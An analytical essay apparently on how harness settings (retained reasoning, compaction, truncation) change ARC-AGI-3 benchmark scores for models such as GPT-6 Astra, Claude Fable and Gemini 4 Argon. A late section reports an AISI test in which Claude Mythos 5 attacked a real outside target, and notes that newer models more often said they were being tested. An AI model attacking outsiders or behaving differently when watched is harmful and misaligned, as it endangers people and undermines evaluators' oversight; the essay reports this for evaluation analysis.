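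The software that differed was the harness, which does for a language model much of what wrappers do for an Atari agent. It controls what history the model sees, which tools it has and what happens when an answer is malformed. For an agent that writes software, the environment also includes a container (an isolated copy of an operating system with the task's files inside), a particular version of the task, and limits on time and memory. These limits can change a score even when the model stays the same. If an agent's correct solution needs three gigabytes of memory and the container allows two, the operating system kills the program and the agent fails. A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the machine and of the connection to the model. AtariBench avoids this by pausing the game between answers.

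### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games in which an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan without instructions. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Progress through the levels is the only sign that it is doing the right thing.

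The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person would get, because each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. "Human level" depends on which human results are used in the formula, as it did for Atari, where the human scores came from a single games tester.

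There are 25 public games, and ARC Prize uses a separate semi-private set for its official scores. Keeping games hidden matters because they are deterministic, so anyone who has solved a public game can record the winning actions and replay them, as the Brute did in Atari.

### What the standard harness threw away

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. OpenAI's researchers found this puzzling because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed, so they looked at what the harness passed to it.

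They found that, immediately after each action, the harness deleted the private reasoning that models like Sol write before acting. Sol could still read a record of its moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also used rolling truncation, which removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell and with no other text, the model could look back over at most 42 screens.

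Frame stacking similarly limits an Atari agent to recent frames, but Sol could write notes to itself, so its score depended partly on how well it chose what to write down.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning from turn to turn and replacing truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

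Outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The model's weights stay the same. Their result lets readers compare three harnesses on one model and one set of games.

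| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
| --- | --- |
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat too high as an estimate of the score from a single attempt. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, used more reasoning effort to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. Keeping the better of two equally good but noisy attempts raises the expected score by a little over half a standard deviation. That can't explain the 57-point lead over OpenAI's harness, though some of the lead may come from the extra effort on the low-scoring games.

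A harness may also suit the public games better than unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Schema's method is more general than a strategy for one game, and purpose-built systems can do well on hidden games, as Tufa Labs did when it won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. But scores on public games can't show how much of Schema's advantage would carry over to hidden ones.

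### Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra were the two that OpenAI had switched on in July. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

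| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

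The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. At equal effort the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points, so there is no single "harness effect" to subtract from a score.

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter, where all six scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, but with the Standard harness the scores spread over 45 points. A researcher who used only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs a great deal of reasoning to play these games, while one who used only the adapter would conclude that it needs almost none. With the Standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after every move, so it probably has to redo that reasoning each time and doesn't redo enough at low effort.

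The bottom row is harder to explain. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the adapter has no reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the score by 61.5 points. In that case the gain must come from compaction or from some other difference between the harnesses. OpenAI's July experiment can't be used to identify the source, because the published scores compare both settings off with both on. It would also need a run with only the reasoning retained and another with only compaction. Repeating all four combinations five times would take 20 runs and cost about $350,000, even at the price of Astra's cheapest run.

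ARC Prize's scores come from single runs, so the table doesn't directly show how much they vary by chance. Differences of a point or two probably mean little, since "high" beat "max" by 1.3 points in the adapter column. In the Standard column, the no-effort setting beat the low-effort setting by 17.7 points. Either something about the low setting hurt Astra, or single runs on this harness can vary a lot. If they do, small leads on it would be hard to trust.

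### Who is ahead

ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release without labeling the harness, although most readers use such scores to compare companies' models. The scores listed for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal gives, so Fable's listed score is probably an adapter score too.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
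| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points on the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 with the adapters, because Astra gains 13.2 points more than Fable from the change. With Mowshowitz's figure of 79% for Fable, the order still reverses and Astra still finishes 2.3 points ahead.

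Neither lead supports a strong claim. A 2.3-point difference is smaller than the spread of Astra's adapter scores across effort levels in September, and scores near 100% leave little room to separate good models. The models' scores differ much more under the Standard harness, but those scores partly measure how well a model takes notes under an unusual restriction.

The missing labels also distort comparisons over time. The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. On the Standard harness, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points came with the change of harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own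 software, and noted that ARC Prize had published both numbers on launch day.

That headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness supplied no rules, goals or solutions for any game, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, though that was on the public games. Reaching 99.9% took both a better model and a better harness. Even the lower score is far above the 0.51% that the best model scored at the benchmark's launch in March.

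### Two readings of the gap

ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In reply to OpenAI's July results, it said that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. The underlying worry is that a clever harness adds its builders' intelligence to the model's score, as the Duke experiment showed.

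OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It says its models learned to act with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex both keep that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures a system few customers use. On this reading, the Standard harness is just another configuration that suits some models better than others. The Decoder adds that part of the dispute is whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features found in Anthropic's.

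The worry about hand-built harnesses seems weak when applied to these two settings. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising a long conversation are general-purpose functions, and they contain nothing about puzzles. ARC Prize also tries to give people and machines the same conditions, and its human testers obviously remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. (They had no scratch pad, so the Standard harness's notes don't match the human conditions either.)

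ARC Prize has the better argument about comparisons between companies. Each adapter is different software from a different developer, so a difference between two adapter scores combines the effects of the models and their context management. ARC Prize also cannot read the preserved reasoning, but it can read the notes in the Standard harness and see what the model had worked out.

ARC Prize now reports both scores, and which one to quote depends on the claim. The adapter score measures how efficiently OpenAI's system, as customers can use it, solves these games. In September, Astra at maximum effort with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Standard score is the appropriate one for comparing how well Astra and Fable cope with nothing but their own notes.

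It also tried a third arrangement, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built map readers, search programs and planners for individual games, including one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

### A replay with one detail changed

The settings of a safety test determine what an agent can do wrong. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test in July 2026 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real target outside the test. The institute described its investigation that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

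Both settings affect what can be concluded from the incident. The test ran with the safeguards off, so its attack rate is not an estimate for customers whose requests pass through them. The model also had internet access. In a container with no connection, the same model could not have reached anyone outside, so the absence of attacks on outsiders would have been evidence more about the container than about the model.

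The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall. Because the rest of the scenario stayed the same, this is much better evidence than a comparison of two different tests. It counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it hadn't been told that a real person was involved. It doesn't fully exclude the possibility that the model took the whole situation for an exercise, since it may not have believed the statement. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may partly reflect how realistic the environment seemed to them.

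### What ARC Prize requires of a reported score

ARC Prize's published testing policy covers many of the settings that Atari and MuJoCo papers used to leave out. For each model, a public configuration file records the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. Tools such as code execution are off unless the file states otherwise, and web search stays off because it could leak the hidden games. ARC-AGI-3 results must include the harness's name, and replays show every move. An outside panel of three academics reviews the policy but not each result.

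Outside teams that want ARC Prize to verify a score must submit code that runs in a Kaggle notebook, an online programming environment, in under 12 hours and for at most $10,000. As a check against overfitting, their scores on the public and semi-private games must also be within 15 points of each other. ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher because the public games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% compared with 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

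ARC Prize does not always follow the policy. The unlabelled column on the *Results* page is one example. Another is the $10,000 limit, which the policy also applies to ARC Prize's own semi-private runs. All 12 of Astra's runs in September cost more than that, and the most expensive cost almost five times as much. The limit is an environment setting because a run that stops at the limit leaves levels unfinished. Enforcing it would also have affected the Standard harness more, since those runs cost more at every level of effort.

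The policy's labels distinguish the two harnesses but not successive releases of the same one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes beta software that accepts actions as free text or in a structured format and asks the model again when a structured answer is invalid. If a later release counted an invalid answer as a wasted move, a model that often made formatting mistakes would get a lower efficiency score without playing any worse. Gym's developers promised a new version number for changes of that kind. Because ARC Prize's code is public, researchers can make such changes traceable by recording the exact repository revision next to the harness's name.
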